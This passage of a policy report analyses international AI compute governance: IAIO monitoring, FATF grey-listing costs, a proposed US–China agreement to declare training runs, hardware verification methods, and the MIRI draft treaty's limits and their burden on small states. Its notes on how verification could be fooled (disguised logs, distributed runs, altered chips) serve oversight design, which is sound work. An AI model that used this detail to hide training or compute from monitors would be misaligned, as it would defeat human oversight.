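Trager and colleagues accept that smaller or less developed states could not build or maintain such an agency. They would let the IAIO monitor firms on a state's behalf, saving it the cost of setting up a technical agency, keeping it current and protecting its data. The state would still have to pass the law and punish any firm the monitors caught breaking it. Whether this was cheap for the state would depend on who funded the monitors. The same question arises for regulators that several states share.

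States that used the monitoring service would have to admit inspectors from the IAIO, while the United States and China would inspect their own firms through their own agencies. Trager and colleagues prefer national inspection because international inspectors at a leading developer could learn its technical secrets and spread them. A state that borrowed monitors would have few AI secrets to lose, but its only large data centre might also hold the records of its banks and hospitals. Members could also turn the service into an obligation by making such monitoring a condition of trade, an option that Trager and colleagues mention but expect to be controversial.

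### Inspection in exchange for technology

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They also accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection, to show that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, the treaty promises them access to civilian nuclear technology. Article III bars members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to these states unless the safeguards apply. The Secure Chips Agreement would apply the same rule to chips.

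Even a country that will never build a reactor can gain from this exchange, because the IAEA also helps its members with radiotherapy, crop breeding and the study of groundwater. Belfield would have his agency both inspect and assist, including with skills and computing infrastructure. The IAEA pays for inspections mainly from its regular budget, to which every member must contribute, but much of its technical help depends on voluntary contributions. An AI agency funded the same way would have guaranteed funding for inspections but not for much of its assistance.

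The nuclear exchange is also unequal. The treaty lets five states keep their weapons and exempts them from the inspections it requires of everyone else. Belfield concedes that his chip agreement could draw the same complaint of dividing the world into states that may have a dangerous capability and states that may not. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip buyers that might resent it. He answers that American export controls already affect the whole world market and will last, so the realistic comparison is with those controls, not with free trade. This is a fair answer to an objection from the United Arab Emirates, but it is weaker for a country that the controls hardly affect today, because the certificate would be an additional burden.

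Since the early 1970s, the IAEA has offered states with very little nuclear material a Small Quantities Protocol, which suspends most of the detailed rules on reporting and inspection. A state qualifies if it holds less than certain amounts, such as one kilogram of plutonium or ten tonnes of natural uranium, and has no material in a reactor or other nuclear facility. About a hundred states have such a protocol. They still promise to use all their material peacefully, and they must still account for it.

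The original protocol went too far by excusing states from reporting even the small amounts they held and leaving the IAEA unable to check that they qualified. In 2005 the agency's board revised the protocol to require states to declare their material, tell the agency as soon as they decide to build a nuclear facility, and admit inspectors. But each existing protocol changed only if the state holding it agreed. Saudi Arabia kept the old version while it built its first research reactor, and didn't ask to give it up until 2024.

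A similar protocol for chips would help countries with only one data centre. The 1,000-chip threshold of Trager and colleagues exempts small sites, but a country with a single site just above it would need the whole regulatory apparatus. A chip protocol could instead set a national limit. A country with 2,000 H100s would need almost five months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, even if it used the chips for nothing else. An annual declaration and a right of inspection might be enough there. The Diffusion framework's exception for small orders rested on similar reasoning.

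The Saudi case suggests where this could fail. A reactor takes years to build, but a country can multiply its stock of chips in months, so the lighter rules would have to end when someone orders the chips, not when the chips start running. Exporters could report those orders. The protocol would not cover chips that a firm rents in another country, but that country's regulator could.

### What a place on the grey list costs

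The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which Trager and colleagues use as a model, offers better evidence about penalties because it has been listing countries long enough for economists to measure what happens to them afterward. The G7 created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it now also sets standards on terrorist financing. In a mutual evaluation, officials from other countries and international bodies examine whether a state's laws meet the FATF's 40 Recommendations and whether its system achieves 11 practical outcomes, such as catching and convicting money launderers.

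A country with poor results normally has a year to improve. If it does not improve enough, it agrees to an action plan and goes on the public list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", known as the grey list. This listing does not formally restrict transactions, but it can still harm the country because foreign banks may decide that the extra checks on customers there cost more than the business is worth. Countries that do not cooperate go on the black list, and the FATF calls on other states to take measures against them.

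Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimated the damage from quarterly data for 2000 to 2017. Their main sample had 81 countries, mostly emerging and developing economies, of which 28 had been on the list. In simplified form, the model was:

inflow = a × listed + controls + country effect + error

Here "inflow" is foreign investment and lending as a percentage of GDP, and "listed" equals 1 from three quarters before a listing to three quarters after it. The number a is the effect to be estimated.

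Listed countries differ from others in many ways that also affect investment, so the estimate has to control for those differences. Kida and Paetzold had 2,842 candidate variables, built from data such as exchange rates, credit ratings and American interest rates, which is far too many for an ordinary regression. They used lasso, a technique that discards variables that add little to a prediction, once to find the variables that predict capital inflows and again to find those that predict listing. They then estimated the effect of listing, a, with an ordinary regression that controlled for every variable either run had kept. This guards against dropping a variable that affects both listing and investment.

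They found that listing reduced inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.6 to 10.5. The data measure each quarter's inflows against that quarter's GDP, so a country with an annual GDP of 20 billion dollars, or 5 billion a quarter, has an estimated loss of 380 million dollars a quarter. Residents also sent less money abroad, by about 3 per cent of GDP in a simpler comparison of the quarters around each listing, so not all of the fall in inflows was lost income.

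The estimate is also somewhat fragile. Only 0.7 per cent of the observations come from listing periods, and the result ranges from 4.8 to 8.2 per cent depending on the length of the period used around the listing. Kida and Paetzold note that several earlier studies found little or no effect. But one of the more persuasive studies, which used records of international payments, found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments.

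*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a working paper of the Inter-American Development Bank, gives a newer and much smaller estimate: a fall in inflows of 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or 65 to 130 million dollars a quarter for the same country. Part of the difference arises because Lagarda and Verastegui tried to isolate the effect of formal listing from whatever banks had already done during the evaluation, so the full cost of a bad evaluation could be higher. Together, the two papers make it hard to believe that listing is harmless, but they do not settle how large the harm is.

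For low-capacity states, where the losses fall and how long they last matter more than the average. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and that only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost flow returned after a country left the list. They suggest that banks cut ties quickly and rebuild them slowly. They also cite a 2023 study by De Koker and colleagues, which links listing to less development aid and less lending from multilateral banks. If that is right, listing takes away some of the money a poor government would use to fix the problem.

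The system relies partly on the threat of these losses. A La Trobe University study (2024) for the German development agency GIZ reports that people have used accounts of the economic damage to raise compliance. In some countries, businesses and civil society groups used them to pressure their own governments.

The 7.6 per cent figure would be a poor forecast for an AI regime. Every economy needs foreign capital, but few need advanced chips, so a ban on chip sales would usually cost a low-capacity state much less. A ban on products that contain AI from uncertified states could cost it more if it exported software or office services. The FATF's experience still suggests that the organisers of a certification scheme would not fully control its penalties. If the IAIO put a country on probation, cloud companies might stop investing there before any trade ban applied, and they might not return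 when the probation ended.

The burden of listing has fallen unevenly. Of the nineteen countries on the grey list in February 2021, none was a member of the FATF and six were on the UN's list of least developed countries. Two members, Turkey and South Africa, were added later. In October 2024 the FATF changed its criteria to focus on its own members, high-income countries and countries with financial sectors worth more than $10 billion. It now prioritizes least developed countries for review only if it finds that they pose a significant risk, and it gives them two years to improve instead of one.

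This reform lowers the likely penalty for the poorest states but leaves their duties in place. They must still adopt the standards and go through evaluations. The current round puts more weight on whether a system works in practice, which Lagarda and Verastegui expect to be harder to achieve than legal compliance. An AI organisation could include this concession from the start, whereas the FATF took 35 years to make it.

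### What small states would get from joining

Defenders of certification reply that a small state has to deal with AI anyway and would do it more cheaply with help. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a 2023 paper that compares possible international bodies, argues that shared standards save a national regulator the work of deciding which safety rules it needs, and that help with putting those standards into practice removes obstacles to meeting them. It adds that if future rules limit access to powerful AI in poorly regulated countries, such help would give those countries greater access.

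An audit can lead to assistance as well as punishment, as a case from aviation shows. After a 2016 audit found a serious safety concern in Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its officials on site, and France, Britain and Singapore hosted donated courses. The aviation agency reports that Kyrgyzstan resolved the concern, and Trager and colleagues cite the case as an example of the help an IAIO could organise. It is only one case, however, and the agency chose to publicise it.

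Shared standards would save money. Rwanda does not need to work out for itself which models are dangerous, and a country that tried would probably do it worse than a well-funded international body. But in the single data centre example, writing standards is a small part of the 1.5 million dollar cost. Most of the money pays the people who apply them, so the saving is large only if the IAIO also supplies the monitors or the rules for small holders are lighter.

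The more chips a state wants to buy, the stronger its incentive to join would be. Malaysia, whose companies now apply for American licences case by case, would have good reason to join. With published criteria for certification, it would at least know what it had to do, provided the exporting states honoured the certificate. But Trager and colleagues would make certification a necessary, not a sufficient, condition for chip exports, so the United States could still refuse a licence to a certified Malaysia. They would also allow leading states to run their own assessments alongside the IAIO's, as the United States does in aviation, so Malaysia might have to pass two assessments.

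For a country with no data centre and no money to build one, a certificate would offer the right to buy chips it cannot afford. The country would benefit from safer models whether or not it joined. Help with computing infrastructure would give it a stronger reason to join. Belfield mentions a French commission's proposals for a 500-million-euro fund for public-interest AI and for a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. Without something similar, the poorest members of a chip agreement would join mainly to avoid the other members' trade restrictions.

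## A US–China agreement to declare large training runs and how it would be checked

A compute agreement could also begin with only two parties. Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China together host about 82 per cent of the world's AI compute, so an agreement between them could cover most large training runs without a worldwide organisation. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through such an agreement as a demanding test case for verification (how parties check that others keep an agreement), not as a draft treaty. Daley is the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada.

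### The terms

Each country would declare in advance every training run above a set number of operations on the types of chip that the agreement covered. A run of that size would be illegal unless the developer declared it and let monitors follow it. Under these conditions, there would be no upper limit on a run's size. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, a developer could still train with 10^27 FLOP, so it would lose some secrecy but would not have to train a smaller model.

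Both governments would have to pass laws requiring AI developers, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that show whether anyone has altered them. A secretariat controlled jointly by the two governments would compare these records with lists of chips and other evidence, and could ask to visit a site if the records did not match the evidence. The governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and on the consequences, such as closer inspection or loss of access to the other's market.

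The secretariat would have to work fast, because a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 29 days on 100,000 H100s at the chip speed assumed earlier. If developers reported every three months, the other side would often learn of an undeclared run only after it had finished and somebody had copied the model, which Daley points out is too late to serve as a warning.

### Why either side would agree

A country that learns late that its rival has trained a much stronger model may have to respond in an emergency, at great expense. With notice, it could prepare. Daley thinks exchanging notice makes sense if both sides expect development to continue, neither expects a small lead to become a lasting one, and avoiding such an emergency is worth more to them than secrecy. But a state that expects its lead to be decisive has no reason to warn the other.

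A simple formula, which is not Daley's, makes the difference between leader and laggard clearer. Suppose the agreement works, so that neither side can win a lasting lead by surprise. Joining then saves a state the expected cost of an emergency response (M) but exposes secrets worth S. Let V be the value of a lasting lead, and assume that the rival loses as much as the winner gains. The state thinks a secret run of its own would win such a lead with probability p, and a secret run by its rival with probability q. It gains from joining if

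M − S > (p − q) × V

For evenly matched rivals the right-hand side is zero, and each should join if the warning is worth more to it than the secrets that monitoring would expose. Suppose instead that V is a hundred times M and that the leader puts p five percentage points above q. The right-hand side is then five times M, so the leader refuses even if monitoring would expose nothing. The laggard, if it agrees about the gap, would accept even very intrusive monitoring. An agreement therefore requires that the rivals be nearly equal or really unsure who is ahead, and it becomes harder to reach as the perceived value of a lasting lead rises.

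Recent American statements suggest little doubt. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that American laboratories had to keep their lead and that China was probably many years behind in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, Beijing may also expect to gain from keeping its training runs secret.

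### What the monitors would learn

Daley mainly argues that better verification can make an agreement less likely. To check whether a run stayed below the threshold, monitors might ask how many chips a site has, how the chips connect, how busy they are and what they compute. The answers would also reveal how quickly the country could expand its computing, which sites do intelligence work and how a leading developer organises its training.

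Missile silos are easier to verify because they are large, stay in one place and have a single purpose. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, which is partly why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of inspection, although disputes over export controls and commercial secrets also contributed. A training cluster falls between the two, because it is easy to see from outside but may do commercial, scientific and military work on the same machines.

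Daley describes a cycle in which a government that fears espionage limits the data it hands over, which leaves the other country less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in that other country then use the doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of espionage. AI speeds up the cycle because software that is better at detecting a forbidden run is also better at working out a developer's schedule from harmless-looking records, including those a rival stored years before.

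No technical standard determines how much doubt about compliance is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from a seismologist. The two countries failed to agree on a full ban, and the treaty they signed later that year still allowed underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection.

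Daley's remedy is to design monitoring so that the inspected side can check exactly what information leaves the site, a property he calls filterability. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this can be done across a whole system against a hostile government. For nuclear arms control, *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes that a state hand over its full declaration in encrypted form at the start, then decrypt it piece by piece as inspectors check each part. The paper applies the scheme to North Korea's nuclear programme. A government could commit to a complete list of its computing sites in the same way, but each entry would still reveal its contents once decrypted.

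The argument applies much more to some methods than to others. A check of which country a chip is in reveals little else, so improving it should make agreement easier. Improving the analysis of a data centre's logs could well make agreement harder.

### How to check a declaration

Ansari's hardware study, published in April 2026, rates twenty mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means working systems or prototypes exist. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and the rest are speculative. Ansari did not estimate the economic costs, so the last column below is based on who would have to do the work.

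| Method | Readiness according to Ansari | Who would pay or give access |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Near-term; analysis of trade data is deployable now | Chip makers, buyers and customs offices |
| Location checks | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware requires R&D | Chip makers, chip owners and whoever runs the reference servers |
| Data-centre logs | Deployable now where operators cooperate | Data-centre operators and the officials who read the logs |
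| Power and satellite observation | Deployable now for coarse detection | States with satellites; power companies that share meter readings |
| Repeating part of a run | Requires R&D | Developers, and whoever funds the computers for the test |
| On-chip attestation | Near-term in commercial form; requires R&D for a treaty | Chip makers, then everyone who buys the new chips |
| Inspections | Deployable now | The host state and site owner give access; the secretariat pays its staff |
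| Whistleblowers | Not rated, because the study covers hardware | States that offer protection or asylum |

A **chip registry** would give every advanced chip an identity number and record its owner and location from manufacture until it is scrapped. The secretariat could use it to work out how much computing power each side has and check whether the declared uses account for all of it. Few factories would have to take part, since fewer than two dozen made chips of the relevant generations in 2023. The registry would be incomplete at first, because millions of chips are already in use and their owners would have to register them. It would also have to include China's factories, which Beijing may regard as sensitive sites.

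**Location checks** estimate how far away a chip is by timing its reply to a server. The server sends a question that only that chip can answer. Light travels 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away, because no signal travels faster than light. A 1,500-kilometre radius around Singapore includes Johor, Jakarta and Bangkok, so the check needs several servers to identify a country. Ansari cites an estimate that the system would need several dozen servers worldwide and cost less than a million dollars over several years, which would make it one of the cheapest methods. It does not show what the chip computes.

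**Data-centre logs** can help identify AI training. Operators already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and with how much power and network traffic. Software trained on such measurements has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. But even software this accurate could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it is right 95 per cent of the time about every kind of job, and a country's data centres run 10,000 large jobs a year, of which 100 are AI training. It would flag 95 of those 100 and also 495 of the other 9,900. Officials would have to follow up more than one alarm a day, and about five in six would be false. Nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who disguise their work, and a provider sees only its own part of a run that uses several providers. Ansari considers providers' own records to be of limited use for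 a multilateral treaty.

**Power meters and satellites** can find large sites even if nobody declares them. If each H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a run on 100,000 of them draws 140 megawatts for a month. The power lines are visible from above, and infrared cameras can detect the waste heat. Training the language model BLOOM in 2022 drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, which is much harder to notice. No published study reports how often power readings wrongly flag other work as AI training. Satellites need no permission from the country below them. A draft treaty on superintelligence, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), borrows a rule from the American–Soviet treaty on missile defence that forbids either side from interfering with the other's remote observation.

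**Repeating part of a run** tests whether a declared run was what the developer said it was. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with a record of the data used between them. A verifier picks some intervals at random, repeats the training and compares the results. If a fraction f of the intervals is false, the chance of catching at least one in k tests is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 5 per cent of the intervals are false, 60 random tests have a 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent, chance of finding at least one. Repeating 1 per cent of a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 690,000 H100 chip-hours, or roughly 1.4 million dollars at an assumed two dollars an hour. A frontier developer can afford this, but repeating the training requires handing over the data and the code, so one proposal would run the tests on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. The protocols are not yet provably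 secure, and repeating parts of declared runs cannot detect an undeclared one.

**On-chip attestation** could reveal less, because a developer might use it to prove that a run stayed below a threshold without showing anyone the model. Some chips can sign a statement about the software they are running, using a secret key that the manufacturer builds in. The H100 has the basic equipment for this, but Ansari reported in April that such systems did not yet work across many chips at once, as a frontier run requires. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that the new chips would need another four years to spread widely enough. If work started now, that would be the middle of 2032 at the earliest. Ansari thinks it is enough if tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find, because a government with a specialised laboratory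 could alter a few chips but hardly thousands.

Inspectors can count the chips at a site, check their identity numbers and interview the staff. These visits need no new technology, but they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. More ambitious systems, with short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and constant surveillance, are not yet practical. Inspections also expose more secrets than other checks, because the inspectors see the whole building.

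**Whistleblowers** may know things that instruments don't record, such as the purpose of a run or an order to falsify the logs. The draft superintelligence treaty would protect them and offer them asylum. This would cost governments little money. But it would probably work less well in a country that punishes leaks harshly, so the United States might learn less about China this way than China would learn about the United States.

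Ansari's main finding is that the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature. This is a particular problem for Daley's agreement, because on-chip attestation, which might provide evidence of compliance without exposing secrets, is years away. An agreement that started in 2027 would have to rely on logs and inspections, which raise the most fear of espionage, or on satellites and power readings, which cannot show what a site is computing.

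### Accounting for the rest of a company's chips

A list of declared training runs doesn't show what a developer does with its other chips. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, proposes covering those chips too in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (10 November 2026). Frontier companies would regularly report how they divide their compute, for example between AI research, safety research and serving outside customers. Independent auditors, ideally with government support, would check that the chips they can see are used as the company says and that the company has no others.

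Lifland argues that almost every rule for slowing AI development depends on this second check, even a rule that does not mention compute. A requirement to monitor AI systems in a certain way fails if the company can switch the monitoring off on chips the auditors do not know about. Lifland also thinks that delaying large runs is not enough, because research would continue in the meantime and the next run would use all the accumulated improvements at once. Limiting the share of compute that goes to AI research, for example to 10 per cent, would slow the research too. Lifland has only medium confidence in this reasoning.

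The proposal addresses a weakness of Daley's agreement, since a duty to declare large runs could miss much of the compute that developers use for experiments. But how a company divides its compute reveals its strategy, which a rival government would also like to know. Lifland would prefer the companies to publish the figures but does not think this is essential, so an agreement could allow only the auditors to see them.

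The audit would also have to be very accurate. If auditors lost track of 3 per cent of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, the missing 51,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations in 57 days. A country with only 2,000 H100s would need about four years to do the same. A small error at one American company matters more than all the chips in many countries, so there is good reason not to spend inspectors' time on small holders.

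### Countries that host the chips but have no vote

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent, so a US–China agreement would not legally bind Malaysia. But Daley notes that a real system would need the cooperation of other states that host chips, cloud services or parts of a training run.

Chinese developers do much of their computing abroad. Before the November rules, the Institute for Progress forecast that China would rent nearly a third of its advanced compute from overseas data centres by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Fraza's *США обмежують доступ китайських компаній до обчислювальних потужностей для ШІ* cites a Reuters report that Moonshot expected the time between its large models to grow from six months to a year or more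 if it lost all access to foreign computing power. An agreement that covered only machines on Chinese and American soil would miss training runs that Chinese developers do in other countries.

The parties could apply the agreement to data centres in Malaysia in several ways. The United States could require American cloud companies to keep the same records in Johor as in Virginia. It could also make the registry and location checks a condition of selling chips to Malaysian companies. China could require Moonshot to declare a run wherever it took place, but the secretariat would still want the Malaysian data centre's logs to check the declaration. Malaysia might then have to admit inspectors from two foreign governments and change its privacy law so that the operator could hand over customers' records. Its cooperation would be legally voluntary, but it could lose its supply of chips if it refused.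 It would therefore bear administrative and inspection costs under an agreement it had no part in writing.

Host states have had a say in a two-party agreement before. The 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet medium-range missiles allowed inspections at American bases in Western Europe, and Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany signed a separate agreement with the United States to admit the Soviet inspectors. These countries were allies, and all except the Netherlands already had the missiles on their territory. Malaysia also has some leverage, because moving a finished data centre is expensive, but a country that is still hoping to attract one has almost none.

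States with few chips should have less work to do to comply. No site in Kenya, for example, is likely to come near the threshold on its own, so the parties would gain little from inspecting it. This could change if developers learned to spread one large run over many small sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10^26. If the method worked at frontier scale, the parties would want reports from even the smallest hosts, and the administrative work would spread to countries that gain no computing power from the agreement.

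Controls inside the chips would affect every importing country. Ansari expects importers to resist any design that lets a few chip-producing states switch off hardware remotely. One proposal would require a defined group of governments to approve the largest training runs, but in a US–China agreement that group would presumably be the United States and China.

### The talks after Shenzhen

The two governments have announced nothing like Daley's agreement. Their first formal talks on AI took place in Switzerland in 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing sees any American proposal for limits as a trap. The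 two countries did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to open a new dialogue.

At their September summit in Washington, the United States and China added a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* found that the two governments described the outcome in similar terms, although it was unclear what counted as an incident or who would be at each end of the channel. The preparatory talks did not cover American controls on advanced chips, according to a Reuters report in Infostart's *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026).

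On 10 November Bessent set out plans to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, discuss human control of AI, and create the incident channel. He did not say whether the channel was working yet (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026).

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA reported that no written statement from the meeting contains this understanding, and according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Asked what minimal safeguards would mean, he said he and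 Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz, *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). Neither government has announced a limit on training compute or a duty to declare training runs.

Governments would use an incident channel to report trouble after it has begun. Daley's agreement would provide earlier notice, before a model exists. Setting up the channel could still produce some of the institutions that the agreement needs, because a duty to declare training runs would require much the same steps. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in October that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and appoint technical staff.

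Many specialists think the talks should not aim for more. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes a modest exchange of technical practice that leaves export controls aside. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that arms control, which counts weapons and caps their number, does not suit a general-purpose technology. This is a stronger objection to a cap than to Daley's agreement, which only requires notice of a large and visible industrial project. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers any arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future, and nothing that happened in Shenzhen contradicts that view.

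Export controls would be hard to keep out of the talks if the two countries ever negotiated over compute. China's Commerce Ministry says the November chip rules violate understandings between the presidents, and it has threatened countermeasures. A chip registry or location check that helped verify an agreement would also help Washington find chips that had reached China illegally. Beijing would therefore have good reason to refuse both unless the agreement restricted how the United States could use the results.

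## Draft agreements to halt large training runs worldwide

A duty to declare training runs would not stop anyone from training a more powerful model. Researchers who think the next models could be too dangerous to build have therefore drafted limits that would apply in every country. One draft relies on law and inspectors, another on licences that chips need to run, and a third on chips that cannot train large models. The choice of draft would largely determine how much compliance work a state with few chips has to do.

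### A ban above 10^24 operations

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft treaty. MIRI, a Californian organisation, expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Parties would promise not to build it and to prevent anyone in their territory from building it. The halt could last for decades, until researchers have years of success at making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

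The draft puts this promise into practice by limiting the number of operations:

- A training run above 10^24 FLOP is illegal.
- A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval. The developer must disclose its code and training data beforehand, use only methods on an approved list, and obtain written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- A run below 10^22 FLOP needs no report or approval.
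- Further training of a model that existed before the agreement is illegal above 10^23 FLOP.

The last rule deals with the 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many have public weights that nobody can recall, but governments could still stop people from improving the models substantially. The agreement's technical body could make exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, if neither the United States nor China objected.

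The proposed limit is far below the compute used in current flagship training runs. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Berkeley statistician William Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, took four to six months and more than 100,000 chips. At the H100 speed assumed earlier, that is at least 4 × 10^26 FLOP, or 400 times the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues point out that arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. Those powers negotiated their own limits, but most countries bound by the MIRI draft would have no vote on its thresholds.

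The draft also restricts research on better training methods, because a limit on operations would fail if developers kept finding ways to train the same model with fewer. Scher and colleagues dislike this restriction but consider it necessary. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to such research, few enough to check through interviews and whistleblowers. The restriction could be especially awkward for poorer countries, because researchers with few chips have good reason to study how to train with less computing power. *The Closing Window* (2026) outlines a similar regime that would also restrict research on training one model across scattered sites, a method that could help people without a large data centre.

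Checking compliance with these limits means monitoring smaller sites too. Experiments with new methods need relatively few chips, so a cluster too small to train a dangerous model could still test a forbidden idea. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore recommends monitoring chips widely to detect such experiments.

### A university with 24 chips

Under the MIRI draft, each party would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025, and a single cabinet of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips exceeds the threshold. Trager and colleagues proposed licensing data centres starting at about 1,000 chips.

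The low threshold leaves a wide margin of safety, because someone with an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s would need years to break the ban. At the speed assumed earlier, the cluster would take 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and about five years to perform 10^24. Scher and colleagues calculate 7.3 days and two years, because they assume that the chips work on shorter numbers, which the H100 processes faster.

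The draft does not cover a cluster of exactly 16 H100s. But H100 servers usually hold eight chips each, so a university in Tanzania that bought a third server would have 24 and be covered. Its cluster would take 12 days to perform 10^22 operations and more than three years to perform 10^24, or 16 months on the faster assumption. The university's ordinary work would use far less computation. Adapting an open model with 8 billion parameters using a billion tokens of Swahili text takes 6 × 8 × 10^9 × 10^9 = 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP, or about an hour and a half on the whole cluster.

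The government would still have to register the cluster. It would report the chips' location, type, serial numbers and connections, and update the register every 90 days. It would have to give 14 days' notice and get the technical body's permission before moving a chip, and it would have to count a broken chip as working until the body certified its destruction. Moving a server to another campus to get below the threshold would violate the agreement. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every covered cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights, which could rule out a remote campus.

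The government might have to move a small cluster's chips to a larger monitored centre and let the university use them over the internet. Scher and colleagues do not consider this too burdensome, because cloud customers already work this way. The burden is greater where the connection often fails, or where a medical school wants to keep patient records on its own premises.

The approval rule would matter if the university planned a run above 10^22 FLOP. At two dollars per chip-hour, a run of that size costs about 14,000 dollars in computing. Flying in inspectors from two countries could easily cost more. Even if their governments paid, the university would have to wait for the inspectors, and either government could refuse consent.

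A higher registration threshold would spare the university from registering but weaken the agreement. With 64 chips, an illegal run would take six months instead of the two years that Scher and colleagues calculate. They also want to stop developers from combining many small unregistered clusters, and a higher threshold would make this easier to do because each cluster could be larger.

### Two governments with a veto

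The United States and China would be the only initial members of the Executive Council, which would set policy, adopt the budget and approve short-notice inspections. The council would act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. The council could add members and invite other parties to its discussions, but Tanzania would get a vote only if the United States and China both agreed. The head of the technical body could lower the 16-chip limit for up to 30 days without the council's approval if delay posed a security risk.

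Council members would also pay the coalition's regular budget, so a poor state would not have to contribute to the international inspectorate, as it would under the IAEA. Each party would still have to pass a law and search for clusters.

The draft would place heavy restrictions on countries that did not join. Only parties could own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and parties would not export AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-parties. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists limits on non-parties' access to cloud computing among the draft's measures, so a university in one of these countries might not be able to rent chips either. If a country tried to build superintelligence, parties could impose sanctions and, if these failed, take other steps to disrupt the project.

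Any unauthorised training that breaks the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its purpose. A Tanzanian institute that used 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train a model of crop diseases without approval would face the same presumption as a secret frontier project. The draft includes a dispute process to reduce unnecessary action against a party, but a ministry with few lawyers and technical specialists would have trouble using it.

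For each type of state, the four costs would be roughly as follows.

| Type of state | Administrative cost | Inspection cost | Access cost | Penalty cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | The largest chip searches and the coalition's budget | Each other's inspectors at leading developers | New frontier models and, for the United States, its technological lead | Sanctions by the other, though each has a veto in the council |
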